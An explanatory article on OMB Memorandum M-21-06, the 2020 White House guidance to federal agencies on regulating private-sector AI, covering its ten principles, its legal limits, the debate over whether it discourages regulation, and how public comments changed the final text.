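# OMB Memorandum M-21-06: the 2020 White House guidance on regulating artificial intelligence

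## What the memorandum is and what its ten principles say

In the sixteen-page Memorandum M-21-06, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies guidance on deciding whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence outside the federal government. OMB issued it on 17 November 2020, two weeks after the election that ended Donald Trump's first term. OMB's director, Russell Vought, addressed the memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), to the heads of all executive departments and agencies. He expressly included independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress partly insulated from presidential control.

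The memorandum guides agencies that could impose duties on companies, but it imposes none itself. Its core is a list of ten principles for those agencies to weigh. It then covers alternatives to regulation and ways to reduce barriers to AI, followed by a technical appendix on rulemaking and a form for agencies to fill in.

### What OMB can and cannot compel

OMB belongs to the Executive Office of the President. It prepares the president's annual budget proposal, oversees the agencies and coordinates the review of their regulations. The Congressional Research Service, in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (2023), describes two roles that can conflict. OMB must carry out the statutes that Congress passes, and it may also act as the president's agent in pursuing his policies. M-21-06 falls under the second role because an executive order (a president's written directive to the executive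 branch) mandated it, not a statute.

Within OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) handles regulation. Congress created OIRA in 1980 to reduce federal paperwork, and the office still has to approve the forms and surveys agencies use to collect information from the public. In 1981 President Reagan gave it the job it is now best known for, reviewing most draft regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025), that power comes from executive orders, not from the statute that created the office.

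President Clinton's 1993 *Executive Order 12866* governs the review. Under the order, agencies should regulate only where the law requires it, where they need to interpret the law, or where there is a compelling public need. They should consider not regulating, and should choose the approach that maximises net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. OIRA reviews "significant" drafts, which include those that may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. An AI rule with a smaller economic effect could therefore still be reviewed if it raised novel issues.

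Vought offered his guidance only "to the extent permitted by law". If Congress has told an agency to set a safety standard, the agency must set it, even if OMB would prefer otherwise. The order behind the memorandum, the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), contains the same limit. It does not change the authority that the law grants to each agency, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company or consumer group that thinks an agency has regulated too much or too little cannot sue on the basis of the order.

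Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, treat Executive Order 13859 as a binding law that agencies have to implement. This is compatible with the disclaimer about courts because, within the executive branch, agency heads owe compliance to the president even if no outsider can sue to enforce it. OMB also has practical leverage, since an agency that ignored the principles would later have to submit its significant draft rules to OIRA.

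Vought also addressed the memorandum to independent regulatory agencies, but Executive Order 12866 exempted them from OIRA's review of individual rules, although they did have to report their planned rules for a government-wide agenda. The principles were therefore closer to advice for the Federal Trade Commission in 2020. According to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12866 (Bill Clinton, 1993)*, Trump's Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025 removed the exemption for most independent agencies.

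The wording of M-21-06 is also mostly soft. It usually says that agencies "should" do something, and often adds "where appropriate" or "consistent with law". It uses "must" less often, and most concretely for the plans that agencies had to file.

### From the 2019 order to the final text

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019. Most of it concerns research funding, federal data and the workforce. Section 6, on regulation, gave OMB's director 180 days to issue a memorandum to all agencies, in coordination with the White House offices for science and technology, domestic policy and economic policy. The memorandum had to inform the agencies' regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI and consider ways to reduce barriers to the technology's use. OMB had to take civil liberties, privacy and "American values" into account in both. The order also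 required OMB to publish a draft for comment before issuing the final memorandum.

The 180-day period ended on 10 August 2019. Covington's *AI Update* (2020) reported that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the draft on 7 January 2020 with a 60-day comment period. The formal notice, OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), appeared in the Federal Register on 13 January and set 13 March as the closing date. OMB issued the final memorandum on 17 November.

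OMB issued the memorandum 21 months and six days (645 days) after the order, which made it 465 days late. The news site FedScoop, in *‘Avoid a precautionary approach’ when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies*, put the gap slightly lower, at "nearly 21 months". The public comment period explains only about two months of the delay. OMB was already 150 days past its deadline when it released the draft, and it took another eight months after comments closed to finish the text.

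Section 6 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, to write a plan for federal work on AI standards, also within 180 days. NIST's plan is dated 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline.

### Which AI it covers

The guidance covers AI applications developed and deployed outside the federal government, such as a bank's lending model. It excludes the government's own use of AI, such as a model that a federal agency runs to sort benefit claims.

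M-21-06 takes its definition of AI from the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, enacted in 2018. The Act gives five overlapping descriptions, ranging from systems that "learn from experience" to any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". The definition in Executive Order 13859 would not have helped, because it defines "artificial intelligence" as the full extent of federal investments in AI, which is a budget category.

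The statutory definition of AI is very broad, but the memorandum "focuses on" what Vought called narrow or weak AI, meaning systems that go beyond conventional computing and learn to perform specialised tasks by extracting information from data. He did not say when a system stops being narrow, so an agency dealing with a more general system would have had to decide for itself how far the guidance applied.

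### The ten principles

Agencies should consider the principles when writing a binding rule or choosing a milder approach, and should adapt them to each case to "optimize net benefits". Vought wrote that many AI applications raise no novel issues and that the principles partly restate how federal agencies were already supposed to regulate. Several have clear precedents in Executive Order 12866.

Principle 1, public trust in AI, is more a rationale than an instruction. AI adoption depends on public trust, so agencies should promote reliable, robust and trustworthy applications. In Vought's example, a regulation that reduces accidents can increase public trust and so help the industry it regulates. He also accepted that agencies may need rules to protect reasonable expectations of privacy and to keep AI from compromising people's ability to make informed decisions.

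Principle 2 is public participation. Agencies must give the public ample opportunity to contribute at all stages of rulemaking, as far as is feasible and lawful, with allowances for national security and emergencies. The technical appendix suggests that before an agency proposes any text, it could publish a request for information or an advance notice that it is considering a rule, and hold public meetings.

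Principle 3, scientific integrity and information quality, concerns the evidence behind a decision. Agencies should state a clear public need when they propose to regulate AI, and should hold any influential information to a high standard of quality, even if someone else produced it. An agency that regulates an application should also set out, as relevant:

- its strengths and weaknesses, and what its makers intended it to optimise
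- the steps that reduce bias and risk
- its possible effects on competition, privacy and personal decision-making
- any implications for national security
- the appropriate uses of its results

This is demanding, because the developer will often hold most of the information. According to a footnote, existing federal guidelines on information quality also apply to what an agency publishes when it uses AI to support a regulatory impact analysis (its written account of why it needs a rule and what each alternative would cost and achieve).

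Under principle 4, risk assessment and management, agencies should decide which risks are acceptable and compare the risk of an AI application with the risk people would face without it. Under principle 5, benefits and costs, they should weigh the full societal effects of regulating, including who gains and who loses, and ask whether AI would change the type of errors a system makes.

Principle 6, flexibility, favours rules about results over rules about design. A performance-based rule might cap the error rate of a diagnostic tool and leave the method to the manufacturer. A design-based rule would prescribe the kind of model or how to train it. Vought thought that rigid design-based rules would in most cases be "impractical and ineffective" because AI changes too fast. The White House had already told agencies in 1993 to specify performance objectives where feasible. M-21-06 adds an instruction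 to stay neutral between technologies and to make sure that American companies are not at a disadvantage abroad. Performance-based rules depend on good tests of performance, and Vought called targeted conformity assessment "essential" to the approach. Conformity assessment means procedures, such as testing and certification, that show whether a product has the characteristics a rule or standard requires.

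Principle 7, fairness and non-discrimination, again compares AI with what came before it. AI can introduce bias that produces discriminatory outcomes or breaks anti-discrimination law, but it can also reduce discrimination caused by human subjectivity. Agencies should consider both possibilities openly and, in particular, whether an application may lower the level of unlawful or unfair discrimination "as compared to existing processes". For a hiring tool, the benchmark would be the recruiters it replaces. The memorandum does not explain how to measure fairness, or what agencies should do when a tool treats one group better than the old process did and another group worse.

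Under Principle 8, disclosure and transparency, non-experts should be able to understand how an AI application works, and technical experts should be able to understand how it reached a given decision. One measure is to tell people when AI is in use. Before adding any disclosure duty, agencies should check whether existing law is sufficient and consider whether someone could use the information to do harm. The technology of 2020 could not yet fully meet the requirement for experts. In the appendix, Vought conceded that the difficulty of building interpretable AI can prevent agencies from ensuring the transparency people would need to understand its decisions.

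Under principle 9, safety and security, agencies should encourage developers to consider safety from design through operation. They should pay particular attention to the controls that keep information confidential, intact and available. They should also consider attackers, including those who use AI against a company the agency regulates. A bank regulator, for example, would have reason to ask about both the banks' own models and AI-assisted fraud against banks.

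Principle 10, interagency coordination, is the one backed by an existing process. Agencies should share their experience so that federal AI policy stays consistent and predictable, while allowing for differences between sectors. When OIRA designates a draft rule on AI as significant, it will give all interested agencies a chance to comment. Independent agencies' drafts did not go through this process in 2020, so what Vought called a "whole-of-government approach" was incomplete.

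### Alternatives to a rule

If an agency concludes that existing regulations are enough for an AI application, or that the benefits of a new regulation would not justify its costs, it may do nothing or use a non-regulatory approach. Vought gave four examples of such approaches.

One option is guidance for a particular sector, such as a policy statement, a framework for testing and deployment, or a playbook that an agency writes with industry. Vought singled out cases in which uncertainty about the existing rules is holding back innovation. Such guidance can be very useful to a company that does not know whether a product is legal.

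Pilot programmes and experiments go further by letting an agency relax existing rules. Where its statutes allow, the agency can grant waivers and exemptions, or offer a safe harbour, which protects those who stay within set conditions from enforcement. In return, the agency can collect data on how the application performs and later use it to decide whether a rule is necessary. Vought required any waiver to be consistent with the ten principles, so safety and fairness still matter when an agency grants an exemption.

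Agencies must also give preference to voluntary consensus standards, which are technical standards that companies and other interested parties agree among themselves. This follows an older OMB policy, Circular A-119. Agencies should also consider relying on private certification and testing before they propose a regulation or compliance programme of their own. The danger is that large firms will write standards that suit themselves. Vought told agencies that they must ensure their reliance on private work does not entrench incumbents or raise barriers to entry, but he did not explain how to check this.

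The memorandum's last example is voluntary frameworks, which include datasets, tools, credentials and guidelines that agencies promote or develop. Agencies should start from what already exists in fields such as cybersecurity and privacy and fill the gaps, if necessary with a framework for managing risk. NIST published such a framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, in January 2023. Lawrence and colleagues call it helpful guidance, but note that it has effect only where organisations choose to adopt it.

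### Reducing barriers to AI

Executive Order 13859 had also called for ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI. Vought listed four things agencies can do outside the rulemaking process, and said the list was not exhaustive.

Agencies can open up federal data and models to outside researchers and developers. They may review their disclosure procedures to see whether they could publish more, including detailed records where they now release only totals. Detailed records are more useful for training a model but also more likely to expose someone's private information. Legal protections for privacy, security and trade secrets still apply.

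Agencies can communicate with the public about the benefits and risks of AI. Vought thought a request for information was a good opportunity to do so, because an agency can use it to describe its assessment of the risks, including the assumptions and uncertainties behind the benefits and harms it expects.

Agencies can help develop technical standards, guided by NIST's 2019 plan. This advice has a firmer legal basis than the rest of the memorandum, because the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 already requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique ones, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Vought added that officials also learn about AI by sitting on standards committees.

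M-21-06 also says agencies should hold discussions with foreign regulators to promote compatible approaches to AI, so that American rules do not diverge needlessly from the risk-based approaches of major trading partners.

### The agency plan

The most definite obligation in M-21-06 is a piece of paperwork. Section 6 of the order required a plan from each "implementing agency" that also has regulatory authority. The officials who chair the government's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence decide which agencies are implementing agencies. The duty to file therefore fell on a narrower group than the memorandum's addressees, and Vought did not list its members. His template for the plan, in Appendix B, has five items:

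1. Statutes that direct or authorise the agency to regulate AI applications specifically.
2. Information about private-sector AI that the agency already collects with OMB's approval, and any legal limits on using or sharing it.
3. Priority uses of AI within the agency's regulatory authority.
4. Existing processes, policies or regulations that inhibit the development or sale of AI applications.
5. Regulatory actions that the agency plans or is considering, with an account of how it has considered the memorandum's principles.

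Agencies have to consult stakeholders on the third and fourth items. They "must" identify their authorities and information collections and report on priorities and barriers, but OMB only "requests" the fifth item, a list of planned rules. None of the items covers harms from AI or gaps in existing protections, although an agency could raise either when it explains a planned rule.

Vought set the deadline for agencies' plans at Monday 17 May 2021, a day after the order's 180 days ended. Agencies had to send the plans to OIRA and post or link to them on their own websites, at an address ending in "/guidance". Trump would be out of office by then, and lawyers at the firm Wiley immediately pointed out in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition* that the timetable pushed the agencies' planning into a new administration, under new leaders.

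## Does the guidance lean against regulation?

Vought spread his instructions on when to regulate across the memorandum's opening pages, principles 4 and 5, and Appendix A, the technical guidance on rulemaking. He did not number them, but an agency could follow them in roughly this order:

1. Identify the problem, and check whether existing federal, state or local rules, or private action, already deal with it.
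2. Assess how a rule would affect AI innovation and growth, and avoid a precautionary approach that sets an impossibly high standard.
3. Consider how a federal rule would affect what state and local governments do or might do.
4. Decide whether federal regulation is necessary, and only then consider a new rule.
5. Compare the AI application with the system it would complement or replace.
6. Weigh the full benefits and costs to society, including who gains and who loses.
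7. Match the response to the degree of risk. Doing nothing is one of the options.

An agency can stop at several of these points and leave the application alone, but it has to get through all of them to issue a rule. Most rulemaking procedures work this way, so this alone does not prove a bias against regulation.

### Precaution, necessity and state law

A precautionary approach restricts a technology until someone shows that it is safe enough. Vought did not rule this out entirely, but he told agencies that they "must avoid" a version that "holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", because society would then miss the benefits and America could lose its lead. An agency could still require manufacturers to test surgical robots before selling them, provided that a good robot could pass the test.

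Under principle 4, Vought also warned against "hazard-based and unnecessarily precautionary approaches". A hazard-based rule responds to the harm something could do, however unlikely. Few regulators would defend unnecessary precaution, and Vought did not say how much precaution is necessary.

The necessity test is awkward if taken literally. Agencies should consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary, but they can hardly know that a rule is necessary before considering one. Appendix A has a more workable order, in which the agency explains the need, identifies possible approaches and then compares them. Most serious proposals could meet this test because the list of accepted needs is long. It includes market failures (such as buyers knowing much less about a product than its sellers), uncertainty about existing rules, threats to privacy, civil liberties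 or national security, and the prevention of unlawful discrimination.

The passage on state law could lead to either more or less federal regulation. Vought allowed agencies, in some cases, to act against state laws that are "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" and hinder a national market, for example by issuing a federal rule that overrides them. But he said agencies should consider not regulating where a uniform national standard is not essential, which would normally leave the states free to act.

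### Comparing AI with what it replaces

Under Principle 4, agencies need not mitigate every foreseeable risk. They should separate acceptable risks from those that could cause unacceptable harm, or harm whose expected costs exceed the expected benefits. They should be open about their evaluations, revisit them periodically and, where practical, treat similar AI functions consistently across sectors.

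The baseline is the risk people would face without the AI application. If the application lessens that risk, "any relevant regulations presumably should permit that application". "Presumably" could signal a legal presumption, which holds until someone rebuts it, or it could just mean "probably". Vought did not say who has to show that the risk has fallen, or what would count as a rebuttal.

Principle 5 is broader: besides the type of errors and the distribution of gains and losses, agencies should consider how much risk society tolerates in other systems. If there is no existing system to compare with the AI, they should evaluate the risks and costs of not using it. Vought also presumed that companies would not invest heavily in AI for regulated industries unless it had "significant economic potential". Such investment is better evidence of expected profit than of benefit to society, because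 a product can be profitable when other people bear its costs. But he accepted that legal responsibility for decisions made by AI may be unclear, and that agencies may have to weigh different methods of accountability.

Under Appendix A, an agency estimates the benefits and costs of each alternative, both in physical units, such as accidents avoided, and in money. It describes in words whatever it cannot quantify. Where relevant, it also evaluates effects on equity, human dignity, fairness, privacy and personal freedom. Vought referred agencies to Bolten's *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (2003) for the technical details. The circular is a manual for the analyses that Executive Order 12866 already required.

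The agency then chooses a response from a tiered scale. For lower-risk applications, it can use lighter measures such as disclosure or consumer education. For higher-risk ones, it should consider the effect on individuals, the setting, the need for back-up systems, and how to detect and correct failures. Vought set no thresholds between the tiers. He included the risk that an AI system, in pursuing its defined goals, departs from what people intended. He thought existing approaches to risk were still relevant to this, but that AI may place new demands on them.

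### An invented example

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that reads scans for a treatable disease. The company tests the tool on 10,000 patients (all figures here are invented), 8,000 at city hospitals and 2,000 at rural hospitals with older scanners. The tool makes fewer errors than the human readers it would replace, but more of its errors affect rural patients.

| | Human readers | AI tool |
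|---|---|---|
| City patients: missed cases | 160 | 120 |
| City patients: false alarms | 480 | 120 |
| Rural patients: missed cases | 40 | 130 |
| Rural patients: false alarms | 120 | 130 |
| Total errors | 800 | 500 |
| Error rate | 8% | 5% |

An agency that equated risk with the number of errors would presume that it should permit the tool.

The question about error types complicates this. The tool raises 350 fewer false alarms than the human readers but misses 50 more cases of the disease. If a missed case does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm, measured in false alarms, is 200*k* + 600 for the human readers and 250*k* + 250 for the tool. The tool does less harm only if *k* is below 7. A missed case could easily be more than seven times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up test. If it is, the tool increases risk despite its lower error rate, and the presumption does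 not apply.

Now suppose *k* is 5. Total harm falls from 1,600 to 1,500, so the presumption favours the tool. Harm to city patients falls from 1,280 to 720, while harm to rural patients rises from 320 to 780. Vought told agencies to consider such distributional effects but did not say how much weight to give them. An agency that looks only at the total would approve the tool, but one that gives extra weight to the patients the tool makes worse off might not. If the groups differed by race instead of by hospital, anti-discrimination law could also apply.

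The agency could allow the tool in city hospitals and require human readers in rural ones until the tool works well on older scanners. This would result in 160 missed cases and 240 false alarms, which is better than either permitting the tool everywhere or banning it, whatever the value of *k*. Appendix A's method would therefore favour this rule unless it were expensive to administer. The agency would discover this only if it asked for separate results for each type of hospital.

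### The case for restraint

Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, called choosing between innovation and American values a "false choice" in an op-ed that the White House excerpted as *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020). The White House science office told Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models" in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation*. Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020) described the draft principles as partly a signal to companies that the White House was wary of expansive rules.

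The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argued more fully against precaution in its response to the draft, *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020). It argued that a ban or a demand for proof of safety delays a technology's beneficial uses, such as diagnostic tests and fraud alerts, along with its harmful ones. The Forum wanted agencies to look first at existing law, such as anti-discrimination law, and then to write narrow rules for real and specific harms. Where possible, it wanted the government to provide remedies after the event instead of making innovators ask permission.

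The Forum made an exception for catastrophic harms that are irreversible and highly probable. This condition is hard to meet for a new technology, because it may be impossible to estimate the probability until the technology is widely used.

Both the Forum and the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer favoured "soft law", meaning non-binding tools such as guidance, pilot programmes and voluntary standards. Their main reason was the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than governments can write rules for it. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Trump's AI Framework & the Future of Emerging Tech Governance* (2020), Thierer gave driverless cars as an example. Congress had argued for years without passing a law on them, so the Department of Transportation issued informal guidance and kept revising it, most recently as version 4.0.

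Imperfect soft law can still be better than an outdated rule or no policy at all. It is weakest against a company that ignores it. Thierer kept binding law as a backstop and accepted that some military and law enforcement uses of AI may need restrictions in advance. The Forum also acknowledged the worry that informal guidance can expand agencies' power without accountability.

The Forum's *Trump Administration Outlines Approach to Regulating AI* (2020) describes how the Federal Railroad Administration, in May 2019, withdrew an Obama-era proposal to require at least two crew members on trains. The agency lacked evidence that the requirement would improve safety, and it thought a fixed crew size would hold back automated trains that could eventually be safer than those with human operators. The lack of evidence was a good reason not to require a second crew member, but the safety of future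 automated trains was itself a prediction. The agency also asserted that its withdrawal overrode state laws on crew size, and opponents were contesting that assertion in court when the article was written. If the agency was right, a federal decision not to regulate would have stopped the states from regulating too.

### Complaints from opposite directions

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, reviewed the final text in December 2020 in *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*. He called the guidance "reasoned" and agreed that rules should be specific to a sector and a type of application, and that higher-risk systems need stronger protections. He also thought the ten principles matched the recommendations of leading experts on AI ethics.

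Engler objected to how Vought used the principles, which he described as a checklist that agencies must work through before issuing any new rule on AI. He thought that this, together with the emphasis on innovation, suggested an intent to head off regulation. Vought had written that many AI applications raise no novel issues. Engler replied that many others do, because they can systematise discrimination, enable large-scale corporate surveillance and make decisions harder for people to understand or challenge. Agencies already had work to do, such as ensuring the safety of medical devices that change with new data. He argued that without updated rules and enforcement, companies could use algorithms to get around existing law.

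The text only partly supports the checklist reading. Vought told agencies to take the principles "into consideration", for non-regulatory approaches as well as rules, and did not require a rule to satisfy all ten. The necessity test refers back to "the foregoing section", which is the one on encouraging innovation, not the list of principles. This arguably strengthens Engler's broader complaint, because the innovation section is mostly about the dangers of regulating too much, while the ten principles include fairness, safety and privacy.

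Engler also worried about review by OIRA, which he expected to receive many AI rules because they were novel. OIRA has a relatively small staff, divided into groups that cover different agencies, and he thought it might lack the expertise to judge such rules. He said agencies could face new compliance burdens, depending on how OIRA interpreted the guidance. He also hoped that the agency plans might prompt the incoming Biden administration to write sensible rules.

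Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had feared something close to this. He responded to the draft and set out his objections in *How The White House "Guidance For Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence" Invites Overregulation* and a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Will Merely Kill Us, Not Take Our Jobs* (2020). He liked the warning against precaution but thought the guidance as a whole would encourage agencies to regulate. He argued that a bureaucracy asked whether regulation is needed tends to answer yes, and that agencies had no permanent "Office of No" to resist. He also expected later administrations with less faith in markets to use whatever openings Trump's officials left them.

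Crews listed several openings, most of which survived into the final text:

- Agencies had to list the statutes that let them regulate AI, which he called "a blank check". He thought Congress should grant any such power explicitly.
- Impact analyses had failed to restrain regulators in the past, and agencies were likely to use them to justify new rules.
- References to fairness, human dignity and anticompetitive effects invited social policy and antitrust regulation.
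- Safe harbours, playbooks and voluntary standards let established companies work with the government to keep out competitors.

A list of existing powers creates no new ones, so the blank-cheque objection goes too far. An older statute can also cover AI without mentioning it. For example, a law on the safety of medical devices can apply to a device that contains a neural network. Crews made a stronger argument about soft law, which his allies in the debate treated as the safe alternative to regulation. A voluntary standard written by large companies can burden a small competitor as much as a rule does, and Vought himself warned agencies against entrenching incumbents.

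### How much of this was new?

Engler and the guidance's defenders disagree mainly about whether it added a hurdle or restated existing ones. For most executive departments, it largely restated them. Since 1993, the White House had required a "compelling public need" for any rule the law did not call for, and "compelling" is if anything stricter than Vought's "necessary". The 1993 order also required agencies to consider the degree of risk. President Obama reaffirmed its principles in an order published in the Federal Register (2011), which repeated the instruction to impose the least burden consistent with a rule's objectives.

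*Principles for Regulation and Oversight of Emerging Technologies* (Holdren, Sunstein and Siddiqui, 2011) is an even closer precedent. It gave agencies similar advice on nanotechnology, synthetic biology and genetic engineering when Sunstein was head of OIRA. Six of its headings closely match principles in M-21-06, including those on public participation, flexibility, and benefits and costs. It warns against "unjustifiably inhibiting innovation", and both documents call for risk management "appropriate to, and commensurate with, the degree of risk". Thierer therefore had good grounds for calling the draft consistent with the general regulatory guidance of every administration since Reagan's, though he acknowledged that it added "an element of formality".

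But some of the additions favour restraint. The 1993 order told agencies to consider innovation when designing a rule, after they had decided that regulation was the best available method. Vought told them to consider it when deciding whether to regulate at all. The presumption in favour of applications that lessen risk has no counterpart in the 1993 order or the 2011 principles, and was not in the draft that the Forum and Crews discussed. The 1993 order told agencies to minimise burdens on state governments and harmonise federal action with state rules. Vought also suggested using federal authority against burdensome state laws. He advised, but did not require, independent regulators to apply tests similar to those from which the 1993 order had exempted them.

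Vought also treated old rules differently from new ones. He quoted Obama's instruction to review existing rules, including those that prove insufficient, and to "modify, streamline, expand, or repeal" them. But when he applied this to AI, he mentioned only deregulation to remove barriers. He did not ask agencies to look for areas where AI had made existing protections too weak, which was Engler's concern.

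Other passages make it hard to read the memorandum as a general instruction not to regulate. Vought wrote that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" that address specific risks could help American companies compete. In his example of a rule that reduces accidents, industry also benefits. He accepted that privacy may need rules without tying this to any benefit to industry, and he wrote that the risks AI poses to privacy, civil liberties and safety "must be carefully assessed and appropriately addressed". An agency with evidence of a specific harm could cite these passages to OIRA in support of a rule.

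## What commenters asked for and what changed in the final text

Between 13 January and 13 March 2020, OMB took comments on the draft through regulations.gov, the government's website for consultations, and promised to post all of them there unchanged. Several organisations also posted their comments, or summaries of them, on their own websites.

The final memorandum does not mention the consultation or give reasons for any change, so readers have to infer the commenters' influence by comparing their filings with the January draft and the November text. OMB explained its decisions for a later memorandum, on federal agencies' own use of AI. Its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) discusses the main points in 208 submissions and explains why officials accepted or rejected them. For example, some commenters objected to an exemption for national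 security systems, and OMB replied that the president's order required it.

If an unusual phrase is in a filing and in the final text but not in the draft, OMB probably borrowed it. A shared idea is much weaker evidence, because several commenters often wanted the same thing, and officials at OMB, or in the White House offices that had to coordinate with it, could have had the idea themselves. The technology trade group TechNet, for instance, emphasised public trust, flexible non-regulatory approaches and mitigating bias. All of these were already in the draft, so their presence in the final text is not evidence of TechNet's influence. Even when the final text closely matches one filing, another commenter may have suggested the same words.

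### The Chamber of Commerce's wording

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the largest American business federation, strongly endorsed the draft but proposed changes section by section. At least six of its requests have counterparts in the final text.

| Subject | Request | January draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a rule | Agencies should "articulate a clear public policy need" | "a clear explanation of the need" | The same six words as the request, twice |
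| Technology | A "technology-neutral approach" | Approaches that "can adapt to rapid changes" | Approaches that are "technology neutral" |
| Transparency | Experts should see why an algorithm "made a given decision", and other people how it operates | No such distinction | Experts should understand how AI "made a given decision", and other people how it works |
| Security | Replace "guarantee" with "protecting" or "promoting" | "guaranteeing systemic resilience" | "providing systemic resilience" |
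| Foreign rules | "mitigate regulatory divergences" | "consistent regulatory approaches" | "compatible" approaches, to limit "unnecessary regulatory divergences" |
| Independent agencies | Promote the guidance to them | No mention of them | Among the addressees |

The phrase about a public policy need is the best evidence that OMB borrowed from the Chamber, because OMB added all six words to both principle 3 and Appendix A. But the Chamber wanted agencies to state the need before they considered more regulation, while OMB asked for it later, when an agency proposes a rule.

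OMB's text on transparency is also close to the Chamber's. The Chamber distinguished two kinds of transparency, "understandability" and "interpretability", and OMB adopted the distinction without the names. OMB also left out the Chamber's qualifications, which made its version more ambitious than the Chamber's proposal. The Chamber had asked only that experts understand a decision "at some level", and had warned that this could be difficult for the most advanced algorithms, where attention to inputs, training and outputs might be a better way to hold developers to account.

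The other matches are weaker. "Technology neutral" is a stock phrase in regulatory policy. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, also told OMB that nobody can guarantee a system's security. OMB's replacement, "providing", was neither of the words the Chamber had suggested. The January notice had already described the guidance as being for "all Federal agencies", so OMB may have meant to include independent agencies from the start.

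The Chamber also wanted regulators to consider adopting future risk management frameworks from bodies such as NIST. The draft gave three examples of non-regulatory approaches, and OMB added a fourth, voluntary frameworks, under which it mentioned risk management frameworks. OMB may have done this in response to the Chamber, but NIST was a natural source for OMB to consult anyway.

The Chamber's filing was so long and detailed that some of its requests will match changes in the final text by coincidence. OMB did not meet others. For example, the Chamber asked OMB to clarify when a uniform national standard is "essential", but OMB left the word undefined.

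### Google and the agency plans

Google (2020) called the draft principles a good foundation and warned that needlessly hampering AI where people urgently need it might be one of the technology's biggest risks. It considered existing frameworks a good starting point for AI medical devices but said governments might have to update their rules or create new ones in other areas.

Google wanted stronger language on public participation. It suggested consulting from the earliest stages, allowing enough time for small organisations to reply, and using expert roundtables and "citizen juries", in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. In the final text, OMB wrote that agencies "must" rather than "should" provide ample opportunities to participate, and quoted Obama's 2011 order on the subject. It added none of Google's methods. It kept the qualification that participation should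 be feasible and consistent with legal requirements, which limits the effect of the change to "must".

The draft required agencies to send their agency plans to OMB but did not require publication. Google wanted agencies to publish the plans and take comments before finalising them. The final text required agencies to post the plans online but did not add a comment period. The Chamber had also asked for a chance to comment on draft plans, and wanted all the plans submitted by the end of 2020. That would have left agencies about six weeks, because OMB did not finish the memorandum until mid-November. OMB kept the draft's submission period of roughly six months.

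Both Google and the Chamber wanted agencies to compare the risks of an AI application with the risks of not using it. Google gave the example of drones that inspect wind turbines so that people don't have to work hundreds of feet in the air. OMB added this comparison to principle 4. It had already asked for something similar in the draft's opening pages and under principle 5, so this was not a large concession. OMB also added a presumption in favour of applications that lessen risk, which was a more important change, but neither Google nor the Chamber had asked for it.

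### Clearer rules for banks

The American Bankers Association argued that banks needed no new rules on AI because existing law already covered their activities, but it wanted regulators to clarify that law. It said banks widely used AI to detect fraud but had been slow to use it in lending because they were unsure how to satisfy the rules against discrimination.

OMB made two additions to Appendix A that would help with this kind of problem. It listed uncertainty about existing regulations among the reasons for a new one, and it told agencies to develop mechanisms for companies to ask how an agency interprets its rules and statutes on AI. The bankers had the same aim, but their filing is at best a possible source for these additions, because they asked for guidance from banking regulators rather than a general mechanism and used different wording.

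### Competition and discrimination

OMB went against the Chamber on competition. In Appendix A of the draft, OMB told agencies to consider that companies could deploy AI in ways that favour incumbents over new entrants. The Chamber expressed "strong concern" about this, arguing that AI could just as well increase competition and that competition was a matter for the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, not for every regulator. OMB kept the sentence, added competition to the effects that agencies should discuss under principle 3, and added the warning against entrenching incumbents through private standards.

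Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute had warned about this use of voluntary standards, although from a position much more hostile to regulation. Business Roundtable had asked agencies to check that rules for particular sectors would not harm competition. The new text partly overlaps with both comments, so it would be a mistake to treat industry as a single commenter that won or lost.

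Commenters also disagreed about discrimination. American law sometimes prohibits practices that are neutral on their face but have a "disparate impact", meaning they disproportionately harm a protected group. The American Bankers Association explained that a lender can violate the Fair Housing Act this way if the practice is not necessary for a legitimate business objective, or if a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same objective. A lending model could therefore be unlawful even if nobody intended it to discriminate. The association complained that testing for disparate impact was difficult and expensive, especially for small banks, and asked regulators for consistent guidance on how to do it.

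The Chamber went further and cautioned against any agency action that would extend the disparate impact standard. OMB did not add this caution to principle 7, which still refers to discriminatory outcomes and "otherwise unintended discrimination". That wording fits disparate impact better than a test based only on intent. OMB's only change was to add that people could use AI in ways that violate anti-discrimination statutes. This does not extend the standard, since the statutes determine whether it applies. The Chamber also wanted agencies to consider whether AI could reduce bias compared with human decisions, which the draft already told them to do.

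The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, also addressed principle 7. Its submission, *Comments to the OMB Regarding the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Levey, 2020), addressed only one other principle, principle 8, on disclosure and transparency.

### What the rights groups wanted

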